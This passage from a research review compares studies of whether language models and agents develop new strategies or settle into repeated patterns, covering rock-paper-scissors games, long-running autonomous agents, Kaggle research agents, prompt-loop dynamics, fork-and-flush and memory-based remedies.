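In repeated rock-paper-scissors, a player can learn from results within a single game. Choosing among the three moves at random with equal probability is the best a player can do against an unpredictable opponent, but a player can win more often by finding and exploiting an opponent's habits.

*Playing games with Large language models* (Vidler and Walsh, 2025) reports an early, discouraging result from two copies of GPT-4o-mini playing rock-paper-scissors against each other. In separate one-round games, the model chose rock 77% of the time, and 64% of the games were ties. In 100-round games, where each copy could see the full history, the choices were more balanced, but about half the rounds were ties, compared with a third for random play.

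Vidler and Walsh describe the longer games as converging to a stalemate and suggest that the model was avoiding losses, but the totals don't establish either claim. Ties were less common than in the one-round games, and a total for the whole game can't show whether they became more common as it went on. A tie also had the same payoff as a loss, so the model gained nothing by tying instead of losing. There is some sign, however, that the copies' choices were correlated, since independent choices with the same preferences would have produced ties in only about 42% of the rounds. Two copies that see the same history may simply tend to make the same choice.

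Later models did much better in a study presented at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 411 people. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 simple programs. Some followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would have beaten their own last move. Others searched the player's moves for patterns and chose moves to counter them.

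Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did against the opponents with fixed rules, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. People eventually reached a similar win rate. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller open model, did worse as the game went on. The contrast with GPT-4o-mini is only a rough measure of progress, because GPT-4o-mini played against a copy of itself rather than a program with a pattern to exploit.

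#### Programs that imitate the players

To compare how the players chose their moves, the team used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and repeatedly revises programs. They used it to find programs that predicted a player's next move from the earlier rounds. For each type of player, they selected the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

All the selected programs had the same two parts. One kept track of how well the player's own moves had paid off, and the other predicted what the opponent would do next. The main difference was in the size of the second part:

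| Player | Model of the opponent | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| People and GPT OSS 120B | How often the opponent chose each move | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | How often each move followed the previous one | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | A larger table of the same general kind | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 |

Suppose an opponent keeps repeating rock, paper, scissors in that order. Counting the moves doesn't help a player predict the next one, because each occurs a third of the time. A table of what follows each move shows that paper always comes after rock. The team suggests that larger tables of this kind explain why the stronger models won more often.

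#### A new strategy or a better use of an old one?

The complete programs are more naturally described as making better use of an old strategy than as using a new one. They all learn from rewards and predict the opponent, and the stronger models' programs keep more detailed records. The larger table could be called a new strategy on its own, because no amount of tuning would let a simple count predict the opponent in this example. But the program for people also recorded how well each of their moves had worked after every combination of previous moves. It could learn to beat such an opponent without predicting its moves, and people did eventually win about as often as the stronger models.

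Either way, the difference is between players and doesn't show that any of them developed a new strategy during a game. Each program used the same rules from the first round to the last, including the rules for updating the numbers in its tables as it learned about the opponent. These fixed programs predicted the players' moves at least about as well as a flexible neural network did. This gives no sign that the players changed their method partway through, although it can't rule it out.

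The programs may also work differently from the models and people they imitate, and Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues treat them only as hypotheses about behaviour. The program for people describes their average play, so it could miss a minority who used more detailed patterns.

### Twelve weeks on the open internet

The six agents in OpenLife had no task. Each had a memory, tools, internet access and a budget, and software woke it at regular intervals. An agent could rewrite the files in its prompt that described its identity and way of working. If it ran out of money, it would stop. The study covers about twelve weeks up to mid-June 2026.

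The agents produced a wide range of work. One, called uro, composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and another, liv, made animations from text characters. After mass posting got little response, several agents that were trying to earn money or attract readers moved towards more distinctive writing, better-suited websites and closer relationships with readers.

An agent called sami provides the clearest example of a late activity that depended on earlier work. Around day 79, it collected essays it had written into a book and put the book on sale. On day 85, a stranger bought a copy for $5, the first money any of the agents had earned by themselves. The agent couldn't have published the book on its first day, because the essays didn't exist yet, but it might have thought of the idea then. It would be stronger evidence if the idea had also depended on earlier work.

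#### Becoming different from one another

Masumori and colleagues also measured how distinct the agents became. They used an embedding model to compare pieces of the agents' self-directed output. For each piece, let a be its average distance from the same agent's other output and b its average distance from the output of the closest other agent. The standard measure of separation, called the silhouette score, is

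s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

averaged over all the pieces. It is close to 1 when each agent's output forms a tight and separate cluster, and close to 0 when the clusters overlap. The score was near zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and then levelled off well above its starting point. In the agents' conversations on the chat service Discord, it stayed near zero throughout.

This measure can't show that the agents kept finding new strategies. If each agent settled on a different subject and wrote about nothing else, the score would rise even though every agent had become more repetitive. A thousand pieces of music could make uro easy to distinguish from the other agents even if it made them all the same way. The levelling off after mid-May also doesn't prove that the agents stopped changing, because they could have kept changing while staying equally different from one another.

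The researchers also changed the setup during the measurement period. In late April, they removed an instruction telling each agent that it had no independent goals, and told it instead that it was "artificial life". They also merged each agent's separate conversation histories into one. The agents then started many more activities without a message prompting them. No agent earned enough to cover its costs, so from 9 May the researchers gave each one $15 a day. During the run, they also added new software for memory, planning and reflection, sometimes because the agents had asked for it.

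Some or all of the separation could therefore come from these changes. The agents also used models from four families. That alone can't explain why the separation grew over time, but models that tend to behave differently might diverge more once they have more freedom to act. Masumori and colleagues call the project a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment. It shows that agents can take up new activities over several months, but not how often they do so or what causes it.

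### New approaches that don't help

Bhushan and colleagues measured both how original agents' solutions in Kaggle competitions were and how well those solutions scored. The scores matter because an agent can only build on what works, so new but useless solutions wouldn't support the growth view.

To measure originality, the researchers compared each solution with between 877 and 3,747 public notebooks from the same competition. Software found the most similar notebooks, and GPT-5 then rated the agent's solution from 0 to 4. GPT-5 considered six aspects, including the main algorithm, the representation of the data and how the agent divided up the problem. An aspect counted as different only if it differed from all the similar notebooks.

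Solutions from a GPT-5 agent averaged 1.42, compared with 0.74 for people who had reached a gold-medal score. Two agents built on the smaller Qwen3-32B scored about the same as those people. The human solutions all date from after the competition, when their makers could study what had worked for others and may have had little reason to try something unusual.

High originality could also mean that an agent had produced irrelevant work. To check this, the researchers rated solutions to one competition as if they were entries in another. These mismatched solutions averaged 2.39 for originality, so the GPT-5 agent's work was much closer to what people had done than solutions to the wrong problem were.

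#### How often did originality pay off?

The researchers defined the impact of a solution as

(S − S₀) / (S₁ − S₀),

where S is its score, S₀ is the score of the sample entry supplied with the competition, and S₁ is the best human score. A solution that matched the best competitor would have an impact of 1.

The study reports success rates for whole runs, not for original solutions. About 21% of the GPT-5 agent's runs earned a medal, compared with 11% for one of the Qwen agents. The GPT-5 agent was more original, but it also used a stronger model. Within runs, changes in how much a solution differed from the agent's earlier ones barely correlated with changes in impact (−0.02 for GPT-5). Among human medallists, however, gold-medal solutions were more original on average than silver, and silver more than bronze.

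The researchers then looked at 92 solutions that ranked in the top fifth for originality and the bottom fifth for impact. In 80 cases, the agent refined the same approach. The next solution was less original in just over half of these cases, and the median change in impact was zero. In the other 12 cases, the agent switched to a different approach, and the median gain in impact was 0.083, but 12 cases are too few to show that switching was better.

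The researchers chose these solutions for their low impact, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often original ideas fail in general. In these cases, agents tended to keep working on unusual ideas that had gone badly. Agents were also less likely to abandon low-impact solutions (6.5%) than high-impact ones (16.4%). One would expect the opposite if they were using results to decide when to move on.

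In one run on identifying diseases of cassava leaves, for example, the GPT-5 agent began with a conventional solution and reached the highest rating for originality by its fourth. It then refined that approach until the end of the run, and six consecutive solutions had exactly the same accuracy.

#### Original compared with what?

As its runs went on, the GPT-5 agent's solutions became more original relative to human work but less novel within each run. Both can happen if an agent finds one unusual approach and develops it further, because its work moves away from what people have done while the number of strategies in the run stays the same. Growing originality relative to human work therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent keeps finding new strategies.

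The only test so far doesn't suggest that agents start exploring again when given longer runs. When the researchers let one of the Qwen agents produce up to 30 solutions instead of ten, the novelty of its solutions relative to the rest of the run stayed flat.

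## The view that the setup decides

On the third view, no one can say whether an agent cycles without specifying the prompts, the memory and the rule for keeping results, because the same model may settle under one setup and keep exploring under another.

A toy model shows how this could work. Suppose a model knows four strategies, A to D, and always picks the first one that doesn't appear in its notes. Its behaviour then depends on how much the notes hold:

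| Notes hold | Strategies used | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A A A A A A | Lock-in |
| The last attempt | A B A B A B | Cycling |
| The last two attempts | A B C A B C | Cycling |
| Every attempt | A B C D | New strategies until the list runs out |

Although the model follows the same rule in every row, an observer who saw only one row would be wrong about the others. But no row contains a fifth strategy, so the example shows only how a setup could reveal more or less of a fixed set of strategies.

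### The same model under two prompts

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, treats a repeated prompt as a dynamical system, which is a rule that turns each state into the next. If aₜ is the text after t steps and P(aₜ) is the prompt with that text inserted, then

aₜ₊₁ = LLM(P(aₜ)).

Tacheny embeds each text as an arrow eₜ of length 1. He measures the similarity s between two arrows on a scale fitted to people's ratings of sentence pairs, and uses it to define several quantities:

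- Local drift compares each text with the one before it, s(eₜ, eₜ₋₁), and global drift compares it with the starting text, s(eₜ, e₀). A high value means that the text has moved little.
- The dispersion of a group of texts is the largest value of 1 − s(e, c) in the group, where c is the group's average arrow, rescaled to length 1.
- A cluster is a stretch of consecutive steps in which each text has a similarity of at least λ to the one before, and the dispersion stays below a limit ρ. The stretch ends when more than κ steps in a row break these rules.

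A run is contractive if it eventually stays in one cluster, oscillatory if it keeps moving among a limited number of clusters, and exploratory if it never settles.

Tacheny ran a small model, deepseek-r1:8b, for 50 steps, starting from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." With one prompt, he asked the model to make the sentence slightly more natural while preserving its meaning. With the other, he asked it to summarise the text and then negate its main idea in an abstract way. He set λ to 0.8 and κ to 2, and tried three values of ρ.

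| | Rewrite | Summarise and negate |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous text | 0.82 to 0.95 | Mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Similarity to the first text | About 0.75 | Mostly below 0.2 |
| Clusters at ρ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 | 5, 2 and 1 | None |

In one run, the sentence was still about music bringing people together after 50 rewrites. In the other, the topic changed from music immediately, and most of the steps were about the nature of reality.

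Tacheny concludes that the prompt controls the regime and the model doesn't. But he tested only one model, so he couldn't compare the two influences. His result was also roughly what the prompts instructed, since preserving a text's meaning keeps it in place and negating that meaning moves it away. The setup view is more interesting when the task stays the same and only the memory or the selection rule changes, because few people would deny that an agent behaves differently when it has a different task.

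The exploratory run was also more repetitive than its label suggests. At step 33, the model wrote that reality is absolute and independent of human understanding. At step 34 it called reality a subjective construct, at step 35 an objective truth, and at step 36 a subjective interpretation. In the last ten steps it alternated between order and chaos. A reader who sorted these texts by their main claim would probably say the model was cycling between two positions.

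Tacheny's method can't detect a cycle of this kind because it forms clusters only from consecutive texts that are similar, and in a two-step cycle each text differs from the one before it. Without clusters, the run can't count as oscillatory, however regular it is. A better test would compare each text with the one two steps earlier, as Wang, Li and colleagues did for paraphrases.

### Pushing a run off course

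Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, varied how the software builds the next prompt. If Xₜ is the current context and Yₜ the model's output, the next context is

- clip(Xₜ followed by Yₜ) with the append rule, which adds each output to the history
- clip(Yₜ) with the replace rule, which keeps only the latest output
- clip(Xₜ followed by Yₜ with a speaker's name) with the dialogue rule, under which two speakers take turns.

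In the standard version, "clip" drops everything except the latest 12,000 characters.

Most runs used gpt-4o-mini and lasted 30 steps. Kaplanski inserted a passage at step 15 and checked whether it changed where the run ended. He located each run by embedding the last 4,000 characters of its context and sorting the embeddings into 12 clusters. When he made pairs of runs from the same starting text without inserting anything, the two runs ended in different clusters 35% of the time, so about that many runs would appear to switch even if the passage had no effect.

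#### Switching and staying away

The main test of the append rule inserted passages from late in other runs of the same kind, so they looked as if they belonged. With 20 tokens of inserted text, 41.5% of runs ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed run with the same start. This rose to 51% with 50 tokens and 67% with 400. Kaplanski estimates the halfway point at about 40 tokens, or two sentences, but his 95% interval runs from 8.5 to 242. Chance alone would produce 35%, so the largest effect was 32 percentage points. Off-topic text had no visible effect.

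Ending in a different cluster differs from leaving the original one and staying away. At 400 tokens, 69 of 200 runs changed cluster immediately when the text was inserted. By the last step, 32 of them were still in the new cluster, 13 had returned to the old one and 24 had moved to another. This means 16% of all runs switched and stayed in the new cluster, while 28% switched and were outside their original cluster at the end. Kaplanski elsewhere gives 36% for the second measure, which can't come from the same counts because only 34.5% of runs changed cluster on insertion. By either figure, most runs did not switch and stay away.

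#### The effect of memory

Escapes became more common when the software kept the whole history. With the 12,000-character limit, the inserted passage dropped out of the context within 10 to 15 steps, and runs tended to drift back. Kaplanski repeated the test with a limit of 200,000 characters, which no run reached. When he inserted 400 tokens, about half the runs left their original cluster and were still away at the end. At 1,500 tokens, 75% to 80% did. He didn't test passages longer than 400 tokens with the shorter limit, so the fair comparison is between about 50% with the longer limit and 28% or 36% with the shorter one.

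Fewer runs stayed in the particular cluster they first jumped to, with 51% doing so at 1,500 tokens, 32% at 2,000 and 41% at 3,000. The dip at 2,000 was probably an effect of when he measured, because it mostly disappeared when he extended the runs to 80 steps. The share also depended on which text he used to locate the runs, and it never rose above 36% when he used only their latest output.

This is better evidence for the setup view than a change of prompt, because the model, the instruction and the kind of inserted text all stayed the same. An agent with a short memory may be hard to divert with a single message, but as Kaplanski points out, it is also hard to correct once it has drifted.

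Variety in the inserted text also mattered. With the full history, 74% to 79% of runs were still away from their original cluster after he inserted long passages stitched together from several runs, compared with 54% to 58% when he repeated one passage to reach the same length.

#### The replace and dialogue rules

Nearly every run switched under the replace rule, mostly because the software replaced the model's output with the inserted text, which became the entire next context. When Kaplanski instead showed the model the text for one step and kept the model's own output as the next context, only 12% to 32% of runs switched. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model was easily led.

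The dialogue rule is harder to interpret. With 20 tokens of off-topic text inserted, 70% of conversations ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed one, compared with 58% with 400 tokens. If the inserted text were responsible, one would expect more of it to have a larger effect.

#### Clusters of text and strategies

Kaplanski also ran a paraphrase loop and a summarise-and-negate loop under the replace rule, much like Tacheny's two experiments. He labels the paraphrase loop oscillatory and the negation loop "absorbing", meaning that it collapses into a small region with little variety. Tacheny labelled his paraphrase loop contractive and his negation loop exploratory. They used different models and measures, so both could be right about their own runs. But Tacheny reports that the negation loop never settles and Kaplanski reports that it collapses, so the labels are a poor guide to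 what an agent will do.

These experiments show that memory rules affect where a text ends up. A similar effect on strategies is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. None of these loops had a goal, tools or results to respond to, and the clusters group texts by subject and wording, which can stay the same when an agent changes its method.

### Why keeping only improvements is a greedy search

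The rule for keeping results can affect strategies more directly. Many research agents work on one design and follow a simple procedure, where S(x) is the score of design x:

1. Make one change to the current design x, which gives a new design x′.
2. Train x′ and measure S(x′).
3. If S(x′) is higher than S(x), keep x′ as the current design. Otherwise, undo the change.
4. Start again from the current design.

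Computer scientists call this greedy hill-climbing. It is like climbing in fog and only stepping upwards. The climber will reach a peak, but it may not be the highest one, because getting to a higher peak can require going down first.

Suppose the current design scores 95.0%. Change A alone would lower the score to 94.7%, and change B alone would lower it to 94.8%, but the two together would raise it to 95.6%. The agent tries A and undoes it, then tries B and undoes it, so it never has a design that contains both. It could propose them together, unless its instructions limit it to one change at a time.

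The rule therefore produces a record of small steps from the current best design, even when the changes come from a person with plenty of bold ideas. Anyone can propose a radical change in step 1, but it often scores badly at first because the rest of the design was built around the old approach. The rule then discards the change before anyone can adapt the rest.

### Ten weeks of research by one agent

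*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* describes an agent that worked under this rule for about ten weeks and ran roughly 100 experiments, one after another. Its task was to improve an image classifier that could use attention only to compare channels, which are the features that the network computes. Most classifiers of this type use attention to compare places in an image. The agent logged every experiment, including the failures.

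The work began on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. Accuracy rose 26.92 points, from 69.67% to 96.59%. The agent's first idea, adding a small feedforward network to each attention block, accounted for 21.41 of those points, or 79.5% of the gain.

| CIFAR-10 experiments | Changes kept | Average gain per kept change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 4 of 6 | 5.71 points |
| 7 to 13 | 5 of 7 | 0.32 points |
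| 14 to 42 | 6 of 29 | 0.17 points |
| 43 to 67 (21 recorded) | 8 of 21 | 0.19 points |

Experiments 14 to 42 were a long plateau in which the agent mostly adjusted settings. The researchers, Safdar and Saadeldin, then gave it access to research papers and public code. The share of experiments that changed the program's code, and not just its settings, rose from 5% to 76%, and the agent kept more of its changes.

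In the published record, the agent recovered only briefly after getting the new tools, keeping seven of its first 12 changes but only one of the next nine. Progress was slower still on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, where 18 experiments produced two improvements and raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%.

Some of the improvements may have been luck. The agent kept one change for a gain of 0.01 points and discarded another with the same gain. If the scores came from CIFAR-10's usual 10,000 test images, that gain is one image. Safdar and Saadeldin didn't repeat every successful experiment, and any lucky result the agent kept became the base for later experiments.

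#### Old ideas and new ones

The agent returned to ideas it had discarded. For example, it twice tried adding a layer to the first stage of the network, and the score fell both times. A second attempt can be worthwhile, because the value of an idea can depend on the rest of the design. Blending training images together lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 0.77 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. However, the agent never went back to a discarded design and built on it. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, every proposal extended the best design so far.

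The agent also reached several conclusions that researchers already knew, such as that a deeper network beats a wider one of the same size. Image models usually split attention into several parallel "heads", but the agent kept a single head after two tests of splitting lowered the score by 1.13 and 0.36 points. Its explanation was that splitting weakens comparisons between channels.

This shows that an agent can follow its results even when they contradict the usual advice. It is weaker evidence that the agent developed a new strategy, because Safdar and Saadeldin list an earlier published model that used a single head for the same reason. They also acknowledge that such rediscoveries might be patterns the model learned in training.

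### Was it the rule or the model?

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's caution to the workflow. Their main evidence is that the agent's proposals changed sharply when it got access to papers, although the model stayed the same. But at the same time, the researchers also began to permit code changes and told the agent to base its ideas on published work. Code changes would be expected to rise once the agent was allowed to make them, and this run can't separate the effect of the papers from the effects of the other two changes.

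The researchers also intervened later. On CIFAR-100, they pointed out a plateau and told the agent to prioritize structural changes. On ImageNet, they required bold ideas and gave five example directions, and the agent's later experiments included versions of all five. Some of the new strategies in the record therefore came from outside the agent. An earlier list of suggestions, which included combining several models and learning from a larger one, had much less effect, and the agent never took up either of these two on its own initiative.

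The study never varied the greedy rule, so it can't isolate the rule's effect. The argument that the rule blocks certain paths is logically sound, but it doesn't show that this agent would have taken those paths under another rule. The study also had only one run. Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge this and offer their division between workflow and model as a hypothesis for others to test.

#### Habits the rule doesn't explain

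Their own log shows behaviour that the rule didn't require. After a bold idea failed, the agent proposed only small changes for several turns. Its instructions allowed another bold idea, but it didn't propose one until someone prompted it. When it searched the literature, it kept choosing well-known papers over recent or less cited ones.

In the last ImageNet experiments, for example, the agent had just found an improvement that used a compressed form of attention. It then tried five variations, all of which failed. It repeatedly recommended in its notes a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another variation. The sixth experiment used a different mechanism and also failed. The rule would have allowed the agent to pivot at any point. Similarly, the agent that Lim and colleagues studied wrote a reinforcement-learning script but never ran it.

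Safdar and Saadeldin attribute these habits to the model itself, but a habit that one rule doesn't explain could still come from another part of the setup. This agent had to reread a log of mostly small changes to the current best design, and that alone might have encouraged it to make more small changes.

The case for attributing a habit to the model is stronger when the habit appears in several setups, or when different models behave differently in the same setup. In Ko and Geiping's debates, models with the same instructions drifted towards different habits, which is evidence that the habits came from the models. The first choices of coding agents are weaker evidence, because the model and the scaffold usually changed together.

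These results count against the strongest form of the setup view, which predicts that changing the model matters less than changing the setup around it. But the setup matters too. In the Kaggle study by Yan and colleagues, the same small model changed direction far more often in one scaffold than in the other.

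## Which changes get an agent out of a repeated pattern

Changing the setup around the same model can show whether an agent uses only a few strategies because of a limit in the model. If the model finds better strategies in the new setup, it was capable of more than the earlier run showed. A higher score alone isn't enough to show this, since it can come from executing the same strategies better. Even finding a few more strategies doesn't prove that the model can keep developing new ones indefinitely.

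A person can break an agent's pattern by telling it which method to switch to, as Lim and colleagues did partway through a run. Other researchers have looked for changes that work without anyone naming the alternative.

### Starting again with the same files

A team at Microsoft Research tested one such change in *Fork-and-Flush*. Their agents worked on 13 tasks, such as packing shapes into a small rectangle, scheduling jobs on machines and tracing groundwater pollution from well readings. The agents used GPT-5.6-terra for 11 tasks and GPT-5.5 for the other two. Runs lasted up to 107 hours.

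Separate runs of the same agent levelled off at very different scores. On a programming-contest task called p171, eight runs ended between 68.3 and 100.0, and the gap remained even with a lot of extra computing. To compare the approaches behind these scores, the team had a language model rewrite each submitted program as a specification, which removed differences in coding style. The model then ranked pairs of specifications by how similar their methods were, and software turned the rankings into a two-dimensional map. The map agreed with 85% of the judgments the team had held back for testing, compared with 50% for guessing and 56% for assuming that programs from the same run are more alike.

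Most runs stayed in one region of the map, which the team calls an "idea basin". The agents stayed in their basins even though the scaffold regularly replaced old conversation with a summary. The job-shop scheduling task was an exception, since its regions overlapped and runs moved freely between them.

#### Forking and flushing

Forking gives copies of an agent's files to several parallel agents and continues with whichever scores highest. Flushing deletes the conversation but keeps the files. The team combined them as follows:

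1. Four agents start with empty folders, each with about 6% of the total budget. The highest scorer becomes the leader and continues alone.
2. When a third of the budget is gone, four new agents receive the leader's files and an empty conversation. Each again gets about 6%, and the highest scorer becomes the new leader.
3. The same thing happens when two-thirds of the budget is gone.

This method discards nine of its twelve branches, so about half the budget goes to discarded work. It still did better than the alternatives with the same total budget. On a scale where 0 is the worst run on a task and 1 is the best, it averaged 0.78, compared with 0.47 for single runs (a relative gain of 66.0%) and 0.54 for the best of four separate runs, each with a quarter of the budget (a relative gain of 44.4%).

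The percentages depend on the rescaling, which can make a tiny difference look large. The average rose only from 72.59 to 72.81 on a task about placing relay hubs, but from 23.7 to 57.5 on the contest task AHC014. Fork-and-flush had the highest average on 12 of the 13 tasks.

The team also tested forking and flushing separately on 11 tasks. The table gives the overall result and four of the tasks, each on its own scale.

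| | Single run | Flush only | Fork only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 tasks, rescaled | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| AHC014 | 23.7 | 23.0 | 24.6 | 57.5 |
| Shape packing | 88.6 | 85.9 | 90.7 | 94.4 |
| Contest task p150 | 123.5 | 160.8 | 128.6 | 129.7 |
| Codebreaking | 155.3 | 148.4 | 147.0 | 144.6 |

On AHC014, neither change alone raised the score much, but the two together more than doubled it. On p150, flushing alone did much better than the combination, and in codebreaking, an uninterrupted run did best. With about five runs per method, some of these differences may be due to chance, but no single remedy worked on every task.

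#### Did the agents find new strategies?

In one shape-packing run, one of the four branches clearly changed its approach. Its first submission after a flush moved 43 times as far on the map as a typical step in a single run. A different mapping method gave a smaller jump, 10 times a typical step, which was still more than twice the largest step in any single run. The other three branches stayed where they were. The branch that moved finished at 93.9, while the median single run scored 84.6.

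The team drew the map's regions from the separate single runs, so the branch probably landed in a region that other fresh runs had already reached. The approach may therefore have been new only to this run, not to the model. A run can also improve without a jump. In one AHC014 run, all the later branches stayed near their starting point, yet the final score was higher than those of the single runs.

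Telling an agent to change approach made no measurable difference to which branch won. In each later round, two of the four branches were told to "deliberately pick a DIFFERENT approach". Those branches won 81 of 178 rounds (46%), compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agents may still have followed the instruction, since a branch could try something different and lose.

It was also hard to detect when an agent needed help. In early tests, the software was meant to intervene only when the score stopped improving. In 15 of 25 runs it never intervened, partly because even tiny gains counted as improvement and reset its timer. The team therefore switched to intervening on a fixed schedule.

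### Passing on notes

A new agent can also start with a summary of earlier work. *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (Karimi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a system in which agents work one after another. Each agent stores its programs, results and logs in an archive, then adds a summary of what it tried, what failed and what to try next to a shared digest. The next agent starts with an empty conversation, reads the digest and looks up details in the archive when it needs them.

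In the main test, agents designed a method for copying data cheaply across a network of 71 cloud regions. The team ran each version ten times with OpenAI's o3, allowing up to 100 simulations per run. The best human-designed method cost $626.

| Setup | Average best cost |
|---|---|
| One agent with its whole conversation | $903 |
| One agent with older conversation summarised | $766 |
| Successive agents that inherit only the best program | $700 |
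| Successive agents with the archive but no digest | $682 |
| Successive agents with the digest but no archive | $667 |
| Successive agents with both | $665 |

Passing on only the best program produced about 85% of the total improvement over a single agent, so most of the benefit seems to have come from fresh contexts and less from the notes. However, the single agent ran fewer useful experiments, which may partly explain why it did worse.

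Engram could stay with a new approach that made results worse at first. In one run, the best cost so far was $772. The next agent tried to formulate the task as a mathematical optimisation problem, and the cost rose to $1,104. A greedy rule, which keeps only changes that improve the result, would have undone this attempt. Another attempt failed, but a later agent shrank the problem to a manageable size and reached $644.

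However, the prompt had suggested this approach by telling the agents to formulate an optimisation problem and then approximate it. Without that hint, o3's average cost was $798, although one run found the approach anyway and reached $623. The newer GPT-5.2 averaged about $622 with or without the hint, so the hint mattered only for the weaker model. GPT-5.2's results did depend on the setup, since it averaged $817 without the hint in OpenEvolve, a system in which a model repeatedly edits high-scoring programs.

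### More varied first ideas

Another remedy is to start with several different approaches, so that the agent doesn't depend on one. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) analysed 11,000 runs by agents built on six models. The agents worked on 75 former Kaggle competitions and began by drafting up to five ideas. The team recorded the type of machine-learning model each idea used, such as decision trees or a transformer, and measured the variety of these types by their entropy H. Ning and colleagues used the same measure for groups of proposals, but this study used base-2 logarithms, so four equally common types give H = 2 and sixteen give H = 4.

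Agents with more varied ideas won medals more often, with a correlation of 0.57. Much of this correlation may reflect model strength, since a stronger model could both know more approaches and carry them out better. The three models that won the most medals averaged 3.5 types in their first five ideas, and the other three averaged 2.8.

When o3 worked in a scaffold called AIDE, 70% of its first ideas were of just two types. In another scaffold, AIRA-greedy, the four most common types made up 68%. o3 could therefore propose a wider range of ideas than it did in AIDE.

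#### Taking variety away

The team then tested whether variety itself helps, using DeepSeek R1 in 22 competitions. The normal scaffolds showed the model its earlier ideas and asked it to vary them, moving from simple to more complex ones. In the low-variety version, the team removed these requests and told the model to propose similar ideas. The share of tasks whose first ideas covered at most two types rose from about 40% to 70%. The share of runs that won a medal fell from 45.5% to 38.6% in one scaffold and from 47.0% to 38.6% in the other.

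About half of this drop came from two text-processing competitions, where the low-variety agents kept trying to use the language model T5 and running out of time. Agents in the normal version sometimes had the same problem, but they had other ideas to try. Variety therefore helped partly by giving agents alternatives when they couldn't carry out a plan. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect this benefit to matter less as models become better programmers, but think variety will still help agents search more widely.

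The experiment shows that reducing variety can hurt, but not whether increasing it above the normal amount would help, or whether agents that start with varied ideas keep finding new ones hours later.

### Choosing which idea to test

More ideas are useful only if the agent can recognise the promising ones, and *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) found that this judgment can get worse during a run. In public logs of agents improving machine-learning programs, 70% of the changes helped in the first two attempts, but only 43% did from the sixth attempt onward. The average gain fell from 3.6% to 0.3%.

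To study the judgment separately, they collected 366 pairs of proposed changes with known results. In 296 pairs, one change had helped and the other hadn't. In the rest, both had helped, and the correct choice was the one with the larger gain. Three language models judged each pair in both orders without seeing the results, and a model's verdict counted only if it was the same both times.

The judges' verdicts were correct 82.8% of the time early in a run, but only 56.9% of the time once three or more successful changes had accumulated. Yet the judges gave verdicts more often on late pairs (85%) than on early ones (76%). Ji and Ding call this the "confidence cliff".

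Those judges saw no record of earlier attempts, which most working agents do have. Adding a record improved the late verdicts, but the form of the record mattered:

| History available to the judge | Late verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|
| None | 56.9% |
| Everything so far | 70.8% |
| The agent's reflections on its attempts | 74.1% |
| A summary | 80.9% |
| Only similar attempts and their outcomes | 83.5% |

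Adding explanations of why attempts had failed reduced the last figure to 80.6%. Late decisions may also be harder because the easy improvements are gone, so the longer run may not be the only cause of the drop from 82.8% to 56.9%. The comparison between kinds of memory is fairer because the judges faced the same decisions with each kind.

#### Results in complete runs

The Rehearse method has the agent propose five changes, compare them in pairs and test only the winner. For each comparison, it retrieves similar past attempts and their outcomes. Ji and Ding tried it in searches of 100 experiments each, totaling 4,000 training runs.

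On the nanochat language-model task, an ordinary agent improved the score by 7.1%. Proposing several ideas and testing the first one gave 6.9%, so extra ideas alone didn't help. Choosing among them raised the gain to 8.4%, and adding the memory raised it to 10.7%. The full method also beat the ordinary agent at image classification (2.85% versus 2.10%) and at reducing forecasting errors (54.0% versus 40.1%). These comparisons count training runs but not the computation used to propose and judge ideas.

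The improvement can come from changes in execution rather than new strategies. In one example, the agent lowered a setting called weight decay from 0.2 to 0.15 and got a worse result. It later raised the setting to 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, and each step helped. Of the changes the agents kept, 87% belonged to families that had also produced failures. A rule that banned every family with a failure would have blocked these changes, so avoiding repetition too strictly can also hold an agent back.

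### Remembering more opponents

Memory can also affect cycling. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied this in Core War, a game in which small programs called warriors try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. GPT-4.1 mini wrote and edited the warriors. In each round, an evolutionary search looked for a warrior that could beat the champions of the last K rounds, and the winner became the next champion. The team ran 96 such searches, each starting from a different human-written warrior.

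Three champions form a cycle when a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Increasing K, the number of most recent champions a new warrior has to beat, from 1 to 10 reduced the number of cycles by 77%. When K is 1, a new warrior can win with a trick that beats the latest champion but would lose to an older one. A higher K rules out many such wins.

This kind of cycle is different from an agent returning to a strategy it has already used, because all three warriors can be new. But it could lead to such a return, since an old warrior could beat the current champion.

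Although there were fewer cycles, the champions' behaviour became less varied. As the rounds went on, they did better against unfamiliar warriors written by people, but their results became more alike across the 96 searches. They also changed less from round to round, partly because each new opponent made up a smaller share of the opponents. The code stayed just as varied, so measuring variety by code alone could hide the convergence in behaviour. This convergence was weak and visible only when the team combined many searches.

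#### Keeping more than the winner

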